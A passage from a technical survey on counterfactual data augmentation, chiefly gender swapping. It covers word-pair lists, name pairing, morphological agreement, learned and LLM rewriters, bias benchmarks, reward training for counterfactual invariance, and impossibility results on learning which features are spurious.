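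*SALAD* combines label-flipping edits with label-preserving copies. It finds parts of speech whose removal barely affects a classifier's accuracy, then hides some of those words in a copy of each text. A contrastive loss draws this copy towards the original and pushes a machine-written, label-flipping edit away. On the hard MNLI pairs, accuracy was 73.6% with training on the originals, 68.8% with the machine-written edits alone, and 74.5% with the full method. Replacing the hidden-word copies with random alterations still gave 73.8%, so most of the recovery didn't depend on choosing the right words to hide.

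In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) address both problems with incomplete edits in reward models, which score a language model's answers. They have a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen each of these qualities, one at a time.

These rewrites can also change nuisance features, for instance by making a clearer answer longer. The training data therefore also includes the same two answers paired with an unrelated question and labeled a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length alone.

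The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It doesn't require a list of nuisance features, but it depends on a complete list of qualities. The rewrites are meant to keep everything else the same, so a quality missing from the list could look irrelevant, like the number of children in the edited hypothesis.

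## How gender-swapped text is made

Gender swapping treats gender as the nuisance feature and changes it without changing the label, which might be the occupation in a biography or the person a pronoun refers to. If the swap is incomplete, some signs of gender stay correlated with the label. This differs from an incomplete label-flipping edit, which makes a causal feature look irrelevant.

If the two people in "Mary is a skilled engineer, and her brother admires her" had the opposite genders and everything else were the same, the sentence might read "John is a skilled engineer, and his sister admires him." The occupation is still engineer, and both pronouns still refer to the engineer. An edit can fail by leaving part of the nuisance unchanged, such as the name "Mary", or by changing a causal feature, such as the occupation.

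Gender can still be relevant, however. Readers know that the last "her" means Mary partly because the pronoun and the name match in gender. For a task about pronouns, this match is a causal feature, and only the choice of gender is a nuisance. Swapping every gendered word preserves the match, but swapping only some of them can destroy it.

### Word pairs and their exceptions

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, use a list of 124 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Their simplest method replaces every listed word with its partner and adds the altered copy to the training data with the original label:

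$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

Here $D$ is the original data, $x$ is a text, $y$ is its label and $c$ is the swap.

The word "her" can correspond to "him" or "his". A rule that always chose "him" would turn "her sister admires her" into "him sister admires him", and one that always chose "his" would produce "his sister admires his". Similarly, "his" can become "her" or "hers". Lu and colleagues therefore add a version of the swap that uses each word's part of speech to choose the right form.

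An error like "him sister" leaves the occupation intact and makes the pronoun masculine, but it still reveals the original gender because it occurs only in copies of sentences that were about women. If most nurses in the original text are women, the error can become associated with nurses. The edit has therefore removed only part of the nuisance feature.

The grammatical version also makes an exception for names. The list contains no first names, so a simple swap would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". To avoid this, Lu and colleagues leave a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. Both pronouns in the example refer to Mary, so only "brother" changes, giving "Mary is a skilled engineer, and her sister admires her." The pronouns still match the name, but the swap leaves the engineer's gender unchanged, which is the part of the nuisance feature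 that matters for occupation.

Some pairs on the list alter a causal feature. Swapping "governor" with "matron" or "tutors" with "governesses" changes the occupation. The list also pairs "manager" with "manageress", so "She is a manager" becomes "He is a manageress", which keeps the job but leaves a sign of the old gender.

### Names and swapping in place

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the exception for names can strengthen a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy keeps "he", so the training data contain the association twice.

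They instead swap the names too, using US Social Security records to pair the 2,500 most common male names with the 2,500 most common female ones. Each name becomes a point whose coordinates are how often it occurs for its more usual gender and for the other gender. If $m_i$ and $f_j$ are the points for male and female names, the method chooses the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total distance:

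$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert m_i - f_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

Paired names need to be similar both in how common they are and in how strongly they are associated with one gender. Pairing James, a common name, with Sybil, a rare one, would put "Sybil" almost entirely in contexts that used to be about men, making the name a new sign of those contexts. Pairing John with Taylor, which both men and women use, would sometimes replace one man's name with another's. A program that recognises names tells people called Rose from the flower.

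If the program pairs Mary with John and chooses the right pronouns, the example becomes the intended counterfactual, "John is a skilled engineer, and his sister admires him." The program can still miss nicknames because official records don't cover them.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also object to duplicating the text, since almost every word then occurs an even number of times, unlike in natural writing. They swap each document in place with probability one half, so the sentence about Mary appears once, either original or swapped. Swapping the whole document prevents the people in it from changing gender halfway through.

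Swapping each document in place with probability one half balances the data only on average. Suppose 90 of 100 documents about engineers describe men and 10 describe women. After random swapping, 50 describe men on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a small collection may keep some correlation between gender and occupation by chance. Adding a swapped copy of every document instead gives exactly 100 documents about men and 100 about women.

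Both methods also preserve relations between people in the same document. If the doctor and nurse had opposite genders in every document that mentioned both, they would still have opposite genders after the swap. Each occupation would be balanced by gender, but a model could still learn that a male nurse implies a female doctor.

### Languages with gender agreement

In Spanish, the example is "María es una ingeniera experta y su hermano la admira." Changing "ingeniera" to the masculine "ingeniero" is not enough, because "una" and "experta" must agree with it. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handle this in four steps:

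1. Find each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags (such as feminine and singular), and the grammatical links between words.
2. Change the gender tag of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other tags must change.
4. Generate the word forms that fit the new tags.

The third step uses a Markov random field, which scores a complete set of tags by multiplying scores for individual words and links:

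$$\text{score} = \prod_{\text{words } i} \phi_i(m_i) \;\times \prod_{\text{links } i,\,j} \psi(m_i, m_j)$$

Here $m_i$ is the tags on word $i$, and $\psi$ also depends on the two linked words' parts of speech and the grammatical relation between them. Training on ordinary annotated sentences makes $\psi$ high when linked words agree in the usual way. The factor $\phi_i$ is $\alpha > 1$ if word $i$ keeps its original tags and 1 otherwise, which discourages unnecessary changes.

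Suppose $\alpha = 3$, and $\psi$ is 10 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 1 when it doesn't. Once the noun is masculine, keeping "experta" scores 3 × 1 = 3, while changing it to "experto" scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the model changes it. The verb "es" has no gender and stays the same.

The likely result is "María es un ingeniero experto y su hermano la admira." The name and the pronoun "la" are still feminine, so the edit has changed only part of the nuisance feature. The model doesn't represent which words refer to the same person, so it may also change "engineer" but not "writer" in a sentence about someone who is both. Adding this information would create loops that rule out the model's exact method of finding the best tags. "Hermano" ("brother") is a separate noun, and Zmigrod and colleagues generate a version of the sentence for each combination of genders.

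### Learned rewriters

Word lists can't change words they don't contain, so Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, trained a model to do the rewriting. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained theirs on 98,583 rewrites by crowd workers, 70% of which changed gender and the rest race or age. Their model receives a text, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target category, and should change every reference to that person and nobody else. Given "Mary is a skilled engineer, and her brother admires her," the word "Mary" and the category "man," it might write "Mark is a skilled engineer, and his brother admires him."

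The model handled pronouns better than AugLy, a rule-based program that changed "her friends cheek" to "him friends cheek". The model's rewrites differed from the human versions by 5.2 word changes on average, compared with 7.9 for AugLy's. But a model can also learn the faults in its training examples. *FairFlow* (2024) reports that a model trained on the output of a faulty word-swapping program reproduced its errors.

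Changing one person at a time can also alter a label that a full swap would preserve. Qian and colleagues give the example of an inference pair in which "John saw his aunt" does not entail "John saw his uncle". Changing only "aunt" to "uncle" makes the sentences identical, so the first now entails the second. Swapping both words keeps the original label because it preserves the contrast between them, which is the causal feature here.

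### Rewriting with current language models

The simplest method is to ask a language model to do the swap. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses a one-sentence prompt to change the gender and nothing else. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gives more detailed rules for medical text, including changing the shorthand "28F" to "28M". Such prompts suit descriptions of a single patient, but for the sentence about Mary, "swap the gender" doesn't specify whether her brother should change too.

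Current models still miss some gendered words. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, asked ChatGPT in July 2026 to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. It changed the narrator's dog from "him" to "her" but left the Finnish woman who cooks breakfast as a woman. Draelos attributes this to gender bias in the model. One sentence can't establish that, but a biased model would tend to leave part of the nuisance feature unchanged where the stereotype is strongest.

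Draelos's alternative uses rules for almost every step. A person chooses the new names, and more than 930 mappings change the other gendered words. The rules would turn the example into "Mark is a skilled engineer, and him/his sister admires him/his". A language model then chooses "his, him", and another rule inserts those words into the sentence.

This guarantees that only listed words change, but some of those words may be unsuitable to swap. The list pairs "beautiful" with "handsome", which suits a novel. In training data, however, changing "a beautiful woman" to "a handsome man" would preserve the association between "beautiful" and women. Qian and colleagues leave words such as "pink" and "surgeon" unchanged so that the swap breaks their association with one gender.

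*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) first swaps words from a list, then has Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrase the result with more context. It discards the versions with the highest uncertainty under the model to be trained. The rephrasing is meant to make the text more natural, but it also makes the copy differ from the original in more than gender. If Llama added different details for male and female engineers, those details would be a new spurious feature.

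Swapping only one person's gender can also alter a second feature of the text. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts about personal conflicts in all four combinations of the two people's genders. When the two are a couple, changing one person's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex.

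### When gender is more than a nuisance

Pregnancy has no male equivalent. Draelos leaves it in place, so a man in the swapped *Gatsby* gives birth to a son. In a medical record, pregnancy is a causal feature because it affects how urgently a patient needs care. Deleting it could change the correct label, and keeping it in a man's record would usually make the record implausible. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, therefore does not swap 22 cases involving pregnancy or conditions specific to one sex. Doing the same with training data would avoid wrong labels but keep any spurious correlation in those cases.

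Gender can also be part of the label's definition. Some definitions of hate speech require a target from a minoritised group, so an insult to women might not count as hateful once it refers to men. In that case the swap changes a causal feature, so the old label would be wrong.

Whether swapping the gender of named people does harm depends on the task. Rewriting Queen Victoria as "King Victor" is harmless if the task is to find whom a pronoun refers to, but it turns true statements into false ones, which is a problem if the task is to detect misinformation. The exception made by Lu and colleagues protects such facts but leaves gender unswapped in those cases.

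Other gender cues survive the swap because they are missing from the word list. Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention spelling variants such as "mum" for "mom", and Draelos's list originally lacked "perfume". Names can also survive, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which *EQUITRIAGE* uses deliberately to separate the effect of gender from that of the name. In training data, each of these cues would be a part of the nuisance feature that the swap failed to change.

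A list of male and female pairs also leaves out people who are neither. Swapping doesn't change a sentence that calls an engineer "they", so any correlation between "they" and an occupation remains. Qian and colleagues include a non-binary or unspecified category, but changing "she" to "they" can require a different verb form. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "Does they come here". In *They, Them, Theirs* (2021), Sun, Webster and colleagues trained a model to make such changes, and it got fewer than 1% of words wrong.

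Even a grammatical rewrite can be ambiguous. In "Mary is a skilled engineer, and their brother admires them", "them" might refer to several people, and that reading would alter the causal feature in a task about pronouns. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) reduces this risk by changing a pronoun to "they" only when it clearly refers to one person.

### Measured errors

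| Editor | Error counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agreement rules, Spanish | Missed a necessary gender change | 49% |
| Zmigrod and colleagues, Spanish | Missed a necessary gender change | 26% |
| Zmigrod and colleagues, Hebrew | Missed a necessary gender change | 38% |
| Crowd workers for Qian and colleagues | Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 26% |
| Crowd workers for Qian and colleagues | Changed a fact | 45% |
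| GPT-4o for Sharma and colleagues | Narrator's gender not as intended | 8% |
| Draelos, *The Great Gatsby* | Sentence needed correction | 1.2% |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. The Spanish and Hebrew figures count grammatical tags, while the crowd worker figures count passages. The crowd worker figures also cover changes of race and age, and include any fault that either of two experts noticed. The GPT-4o figure comes from only 50 rewrites, all of which gave the other person the intended gender. For *Gatsby*, Draelos divided the 42 corrections by the number of gendered words instead of the 3,407 sentences, and so reports 1.0%. Some of those corrections adjusted details, such as moving shaving foam from a cheek to an ankle.

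Rewriting seems to change the correct label less often on ordinary tasks. An expert relabelled 125 texts that Qian and colleagues' model had rewritten and agreed with the original label for 116. Most of the nine disagreements came from faults in the original data.

Gender swapping keeps most of its benefit even if it occasionally misses a swap. If 90% of engineers in the original text are men and the swap leaves a random 8% of the added copies unchanged, men make up 53% of engineers in the combined data, compared with 50% after a perfect swap.

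## What gender swapping changes in language models

Researchers have tested gender-swapped text on pronoun-resolution systems, word vectors and language models, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because they tested for different things. Some tested whether a model's output changes when they swap the gender in its input. Others tested whether the model is equally accurate for women and men, or whether stereotypes disappear from the text it generates.

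The causal account predicts most directly that a model's output should stop changing when the gender of its input is swapped. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 sentences that begin "He is a", 90 of which continue with "doctor", and 1,000 that begin "She is a", 10 of which do. If we add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence, "doctor" follows each opening in 100 of 2,000 sentences. A language model that learned these frequencies exactly would give "doctor" a probability of 5% after either opening.

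A classifier can ignore gendered words and still be less accurate for one gender. Suppose it recognises surgeons by a mention of operations, which appears in 80% of male surgeons' biographies and 60% of female surgeons'. Swapping the gendered words never changes its answer, but the classifier misses 40% of the women and 20% of the men. Training on swapped text doesn't remove this gap, because it doesn't change how people write the biographies that the classifier will later classify.

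Gender swapping doesn't remove stereotypes from the training text. If a collection contains ten statements that women are bad drivers and none that men are, adding the swapped copies produces ten statements about each. The causal account therefore predicts that a model trained on the combined collection will disparage women and men equally.

### Early tests on pronouns and occupations

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing the first prediction. They put occupations into 20 templates such as "The doctor ran because he was late" and compared how strongly a pronoun-resolution system linked the occupation to "he" and to "she". For language models, they compared the log-probability of an occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". They averaged the size of these differences over all occupations.

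| Model | Gender difference, original | Gender difference, swapped | Performance, original | Performance, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pronoun system | 3.00 | 1.03 | 67.2 (F1) | 67.4 (F1) |
| Second pronoun system | 2.95 | 0.93 | 69.1 (F1) | 69.0 (F1) |
| Language model, grammatical swap | 0.054 | 0.029 | 83.4 (perplexity) | 84.0 (perplexity) |
| Language model, simple swap | 0.054 | 0.008 | 83.4 (perplexity) | 83.6 (perplexity) |

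A perplexity of 83 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 83 equally likely words, so lower is better. Swapping barely reduced performance on either measure. The original language model's difference of 0.054 in log-probability was already small, equivalent to about 5.5% in probability.

The simple swap worked better than the grammatical swap in the language model, probably because the grammatical swap leaves pronouns unchanged when they refer to a named person. The test was favourable because its sentences contain no names and use the same pronouns as the training swaps.

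Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, measured accuracy instead. Their WinoBias test has 3,160 sentences about pairs of occupations, similar to "The farmer thanked the nurse because she had been kind." The pronoun refers to the nurse whether it is "she" or "he", but "she" fits the stereotype, since by their figures 90% of US nurses are women. A system passes if it is equally accurate on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

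They combined swapping with two other changes, replacing names with codes and using word vectors from which the gender component had been removed. These are the results for a neural system on the harder type of sentence, in the development set:

| Training (F1, %) | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Names hidden, altered word vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
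| Names hidden, gender swapped | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

On the separate test set, all three changes together reduced the gap from 27.2 to 2.1, while the average of the two scores stayed at 61.3. The system had lost a cue that helped with half of the sentences and hurt with the other half, but it was no better at working out whom a pronoun referred to. Its score on ordinary documents fell only from 67.2 to 66.5.

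The bias was also much harder to see in ordinary documents. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the gendered words in these documents, the score of a neural system trained without swapping fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Other clues usually identify the person, so the system seldom needs to rely on the stereotype.

### Swapping during pretraining

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, tested whether swapping during pretraining, before a model learns any particular task, has lasting effects. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia with a swapped copy of every sentence that contained a listed gendered word. They compared it with the public model and with a version given extra training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Lower numbers are better in this table:

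| Measure | Public model | Swapping | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Occupation from a biography (slope) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gendered completions after nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gendered completions after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

The similarity test measures how much closer in meaning "A nurse is walking" is to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". Its score is the correlation, across occupations, between this difference and the share of women in the occupation, so large differences could still give a score near zero if they were unrelated to that share. The completion tests use sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and count the words that a model supplies significantly more often for one gender.

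Swapping helped most when the test used the same kind of gendered words as the training swaps. The word list had no first names, and the score for names hardly changed. The causal account predicts this result when an edit changes only part of the nuisance feature. Swapping also lowered pronoun resolution accuracy less than dropout did, from 0.93 to 0.92 rather than to 0.88.

In a further experiment, Webster and colleagues replaced only names beginning with A to M and tested the model on names from both halves of the alphabet. Replacing each name with one of a random gender reduced the completion score from 3.9 to 1.2 for the treated names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the others. But for the treated names, same-gender replacements worked about as well (2.5) as opposite-gender ones (2.6). Some of the benefit therefore came from mixing up the contexts in which individual names appeared, regardless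 of gender.

The biography measure is the slope relating each occupation's accuracy gap between men and women to its share of women. It did not improve, possibly because the biographies used to train the final classifier had not been swapped, so the classifier could still learn the correlation. Webster and colleagues point out that equal accuracy may require a model to know that people describe men and women differently, as in the surgeon example, and they warn of errors in the dataset's labels.

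Task training brought back some gendered correlations in the similarity test, though fewer than in the public model. Further training on only the swapped copies sometimes overcorrected, linking gender and occupation in the opposite direction.

### Associations between words

Many studies examine a model's internal representations instead of its answers. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether, for example, career words are closer to male words and family words closer to female words. For a word $w$, a set of male words $A$ and a set of female words $B$, the association is

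$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

where the cosine measures how similar two word vectors are. If $X$ is the career words and $Y$ the family words, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \cup Y}$$

Because $d$ is a ratio, it can stay the same even when bias falls. Suppose two career words have associations of 0.3 and 0.2, and two family words have associations of −0.2 and −0.3. Then $d$ is 1.96. Dividing every association by ten makes the bias ten times smaller but leaves $d$ at 1.96.

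Hall Maudslay and colleagues used this test on word vectors trained on news text and on Wikipedia. A value of zero means no measured association.

| Training text | Arts and maths, news | Arts and maths, Wikipedia | Career and family, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| Copies with gendered words swapped | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| Swapped in place, including names | −0.19 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

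Swapping only the listed words had no benefit on the career test because that test represents gender by first names. Swapping names weakened the association, but it remained strong. The vectors became only slightly worse. On news text, for instance, their correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.385 to 0.380.

Vectors can also retain gender information despite a low score on such a test. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* for two other methods, one that subtracts a gender component from finished vectors and one that confines gender to a single coordinate during training. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original vectors, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A classifier trained on 1,000 of them predicted the original association of the rest with 88.9% accuracy for the first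 method and 96.5% for the second. For example, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" even though it was no longer close to "she".

Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran similar tests on swapped text. When names were swapped too, the most gendered words formed much less distinct male and female clusters, and cluster purity fell by 58% on news and 39% on Wikipedia. A classifier still recovered the words' original associations on Wikipedia with 88.9% accuracy.

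This doesn't contradict the causal account, because swapping "she" for "he" leaves the other words in a sentence about a nurse unchanged. Caring occupations could still have similar vectors because they involve similar work, and a classifier trained on some of the occupations that used to be associated with women could use that similarity to identify the others. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also note that "engineer" and "car" may be related for reasons other than gender. But Gonen and Goldberg are right that a classifier of job applications could use these remaining associations to favour men, even if it ignored pronouns.

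### Do internal measures predict behaviour?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether changes in WEAT predict changes in bias on a task. They trained hundreds of models for pronoun resolution and hate-speech detection, in English and Spanish, after making the word vectors more or less biased. They found a moderate positive correlation for pronoun resolution with one type of word vector, but no relationship that held across tasks and languages.

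A later re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), chose the words for WEAT from the task itself. The correlation was moderate to high for WinoBias but still little or none for hate speech, so the choice of words explains some of the disagreement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results show that a lower association score is poor evidence that gender swapping works in tasks. They don't show that it fails, because the study changed the bias by removing sentences or moving word vectors rather than by swapping gender.

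Different measures of behaviour can also give conflicting results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) audited software that ranks job applicants. It found no cause for concern about bias in score changes or in who stayed in the top ten, but it did in the stability of the ranking. An applicant who falls from first place to ninth is still in the top ten, but may be less likely to get an interview.

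### Stereotype tests on language models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared swapping with four other methods on several language models, using three tests. SEAT applies WEAT to sentences made by inserting a word into a template such as "This is a ___." StereoSet measures how often a model gives the stereotypical completion of a sentence a higher probability than the counter-stereotypical one. CrowS-Pairs does the same for pairs of nearly identical sentences.

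The ideal score on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is 50%, which a model choosing at random would also get. Both benchmarks count preferences without measuring their strength, so a model that assigned every stereotype a probability 1% higher than its opposite would score 100%.

StereoSet doesn't measure invariance to gender. Suppose a model assigns "gentle" a higher probability than "strong" for both women and men. StereoSet counts that preference as stereotypical in sentences about women and anti-stereotypical in sentences about men, so the score depends on how many of each the test contains. CrowS-Pairs comes closer to testing the causal prediction when only the gendered word differs between the two sentences, because perfectly swapped training text contains both versions equally often.

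Meade and colleagues trained each model further on swapped Wikipedia sentences. They also trained the dropout models further on Wikipedia, but without the swaps.

| Measure | BERT, original | BERT, swapping | BERT, dropout | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, swapping | GPT-2, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (0 is best) | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| StereoSet (50 is best) | 60.28 | 59.61 | 60.66 | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.35 |
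| CrowS-Pairs (50 is best) | 57.25 | 56.11 | 55.34 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 57.63 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.47 | 4.10 | 4.20 | 30.16 | 35.34 | 37.37 |

Swapping produced small improvements on two tests for BERT and none for GPT-2. The swapping and dropout versions of GPT-2 have almost the same scores on SEAT overall and similar scores on each of its six parts. This suggests that the extra training on Wikipedia, rather than the swaps, caused most of the change in SEAT scores. A comparison with equally long training on ordinary Wikipedia text would have shown whether it did.

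Self-Debias gave better results than swapping on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for both models. It prompts a model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely. GPT-2's StereoSet score fell to 60.84, and its perplexity rose only to 31.91. Self-Debias works only while a model is generating text, so it doesn't help a classifier built on the model's representations.

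The effect of gender swapping on general ability varies between studies. In the survey by Meade and colleagues, the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks went from 77.7 to 77.5 for BERT and from 73.0 to 74.2 for GPT-2. StereoSet also measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sensible completion than to an irrelevant one, and in the survey this score fell by about one point or less. Parihar and colleagues found much larger falls on the same measure, from 79.9 to 68.4 for BERT and from 77.5 to 69.6 for GPT-2.

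Parihar and colleagues' scores were 78.7 and 75.3 when they trained on text that a larger language model had rephrased after the swap, and the stereotype scores were slightly better than with plain swapping. They trained for dozens of passes over news commentary, so long training on a narrow collection may partly explain the damage from plain swapping.

### Reward training in a current model

Modern chatbots go through another stage of training, guided by a reward model. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (black or white), where the difference should not affect which answer is better. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

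Ordinary reward training made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between the groups, even though the prompts were perfectly balanced. The reward model was part of the cause, because it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a man or a white person. This bias does harm when it makes the reward model rank the answers differently for different groups. A constant bonus would not matter, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. In causal terms, the swap changed the nuisance feature without holding the label fixed.

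Demir and colleagues tried four ways of linking the two prompts in a pair:

| Method | What it does | Typical remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Makes next-word probabilities similar for both prompts | Short remarks about gender or race |
| Reward symmetrisation | Averages an answer's scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of such remarks |
| Reward expectation matching | Makes the average scores for the two prompts equal | Changes in substance, remarks about identity |
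| Transformed matching | Compares both sets of answers under the same prompt | Mostly remarks or disclaimers |

Averaging doesn't penalise unequal scores. An answer that scores 9 under one prompt and 3 under the other beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Transformed matching instead takes the answers written for a man, swaps their gendered words and scores them under the woman's prompt. If the swapped answers average 5 and the answers written for her average 6, the model is trained to close the gap of 1. If the reward model deducted 2 points from every answer under her prompt, the averages would be 3 and 4, and the gap would still be 1.

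Transformed matching gave the best results when three language models judged the written answers for differences in advice, tone and assumed ability. Response matching did well on tests that require a single choice, such as whether to approve a loan, but much worse on written answers. A model can therefore make the same decision for women and men but explain it to them differently.

On prompts that didn't mention people, all four methods scored about as high on helpfulness as ordinary reward training. Bias still grew, but more slowly, so none of the methods produced a model as even-handed as the unhelpful one that training started from. Another approach is to correct the reward model itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for stylistic faults such as jargon and vagueness, using rejected answers that GPT-4o had rewritten to exaggerate the fault.

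Some questions need different answers for women and men, so Demir and colleagues labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, should not affect it, or could reasonably do either. When they trained on a mixture and applied their methods only to pairs where the difference should not affect the answer, answers that depended on gender or race did not get worse.

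## Why the nuisance features must be known in advance

The word lists for gender swapping, the ten candidate transformations given to the domain classifier and the choices of human editors all rely on someone's knowledge of which features matter. In general, no program can learn this from the training data alone, because two causal models with opposite nuisance features can produce exactly the same data.

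### Two models of the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a shape, a colour and a label each take two values. We can picture the shape as a handwritten 0 or 1 and the colour as red (0) or green (1).

| | Shape model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Draw the shape at random | Draw the colour at random |
| Second step | The label matches the shape 75% of the time | The label matches the colour 85% of the time |
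| Third step | The colour matches the label 80% of the time in half of the data and 90% in the other half | The shape matches the label 80% of the time in half of the data and 70% in the other half |

In each model, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples. Only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Once we mix the two halves, the datasets are statistically identical.

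Now take any procedure that examines the mixed data and selects an augmentation. It has the same input under both models, so it makes the same selection, and more data would not change this. Suppose the nuisance feature then matches the label only 10% of the time in the test data. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each kind of training data:

| Feature randomised in training | Test accuracy, shape model | Test accuracy, colour model |
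|---|---|---|
| Colour | 75% | 10% |
| Shape | 10% | 85% |
| Neither | 10% | 85% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

No row is right for both models, and choosing a row at random doesn't solve this. A procedure that with probability $q$ randomises only colour is right with probability $q$ in the shape model and at most $1-q$ in the colour model, so in at least one of the models it is right with probability at most $1/2$.

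An experiment could distinguish the colour model from the shape model, but the training data do not contain one. If we recoloured some digits and let the original process label them again, the labels would follow the new colours in the colour model but not in the shape model.

Lin and colleagues tested this with images by making a second version of Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, in which colour determines the label.

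| Method (test accuracy, %) | Knows which half each image came from | Shape is causal | Colour is causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL trains an ordinary classifier, uses its errors to divide the data into groups, and looks for relationships that hold in every group. This works if the first classifier relied on the spurious feature. In both datasets the first classifier relied mostly on colour, so EIIL discarded colour even where colour was causal.

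### Two impossibility theorems

Lin and colleagues prove that for any joint distribution of features and labels in their setting, there is another model that produces the same distribution but in which a spurious feature is causal. This model starts with the spurious feature and draws the label with the frequencies observed for that feature's value. In the example, a green digit would get the label 1 with probability 0.85. The model then draws the old causal feature with the frequencies observed for that colour and label.

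The theorem assumes that the data come from several settings, with no record of which setting each example came from. It defines the causal features as the label's direct causes and places no limits on the mechanisms. Such a limit could let us choose between the models, but it would also be prior knowledge. For example, if we knew that fewer than 20% of labels were wrong, we could rule out the shape model, in which 25% are wrong.

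*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about recovering the separate factors behind a picture, such as a digit's slant and thickness, from data without labels. If there are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent and have a probability density, then infinitely many other sets of factors explain the pictures equally well, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones.

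Suppose slant $z_1$ and thickness $z_2$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent and normal with variance 1. A program that sees only the pictures has no reason to prefer slant and thickness to these two mixtures. If it randomised $\hat{z}_1$ as a nuisance, it would change both slant and thickness.

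Locatello and colleagues add that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To look for evidence of this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

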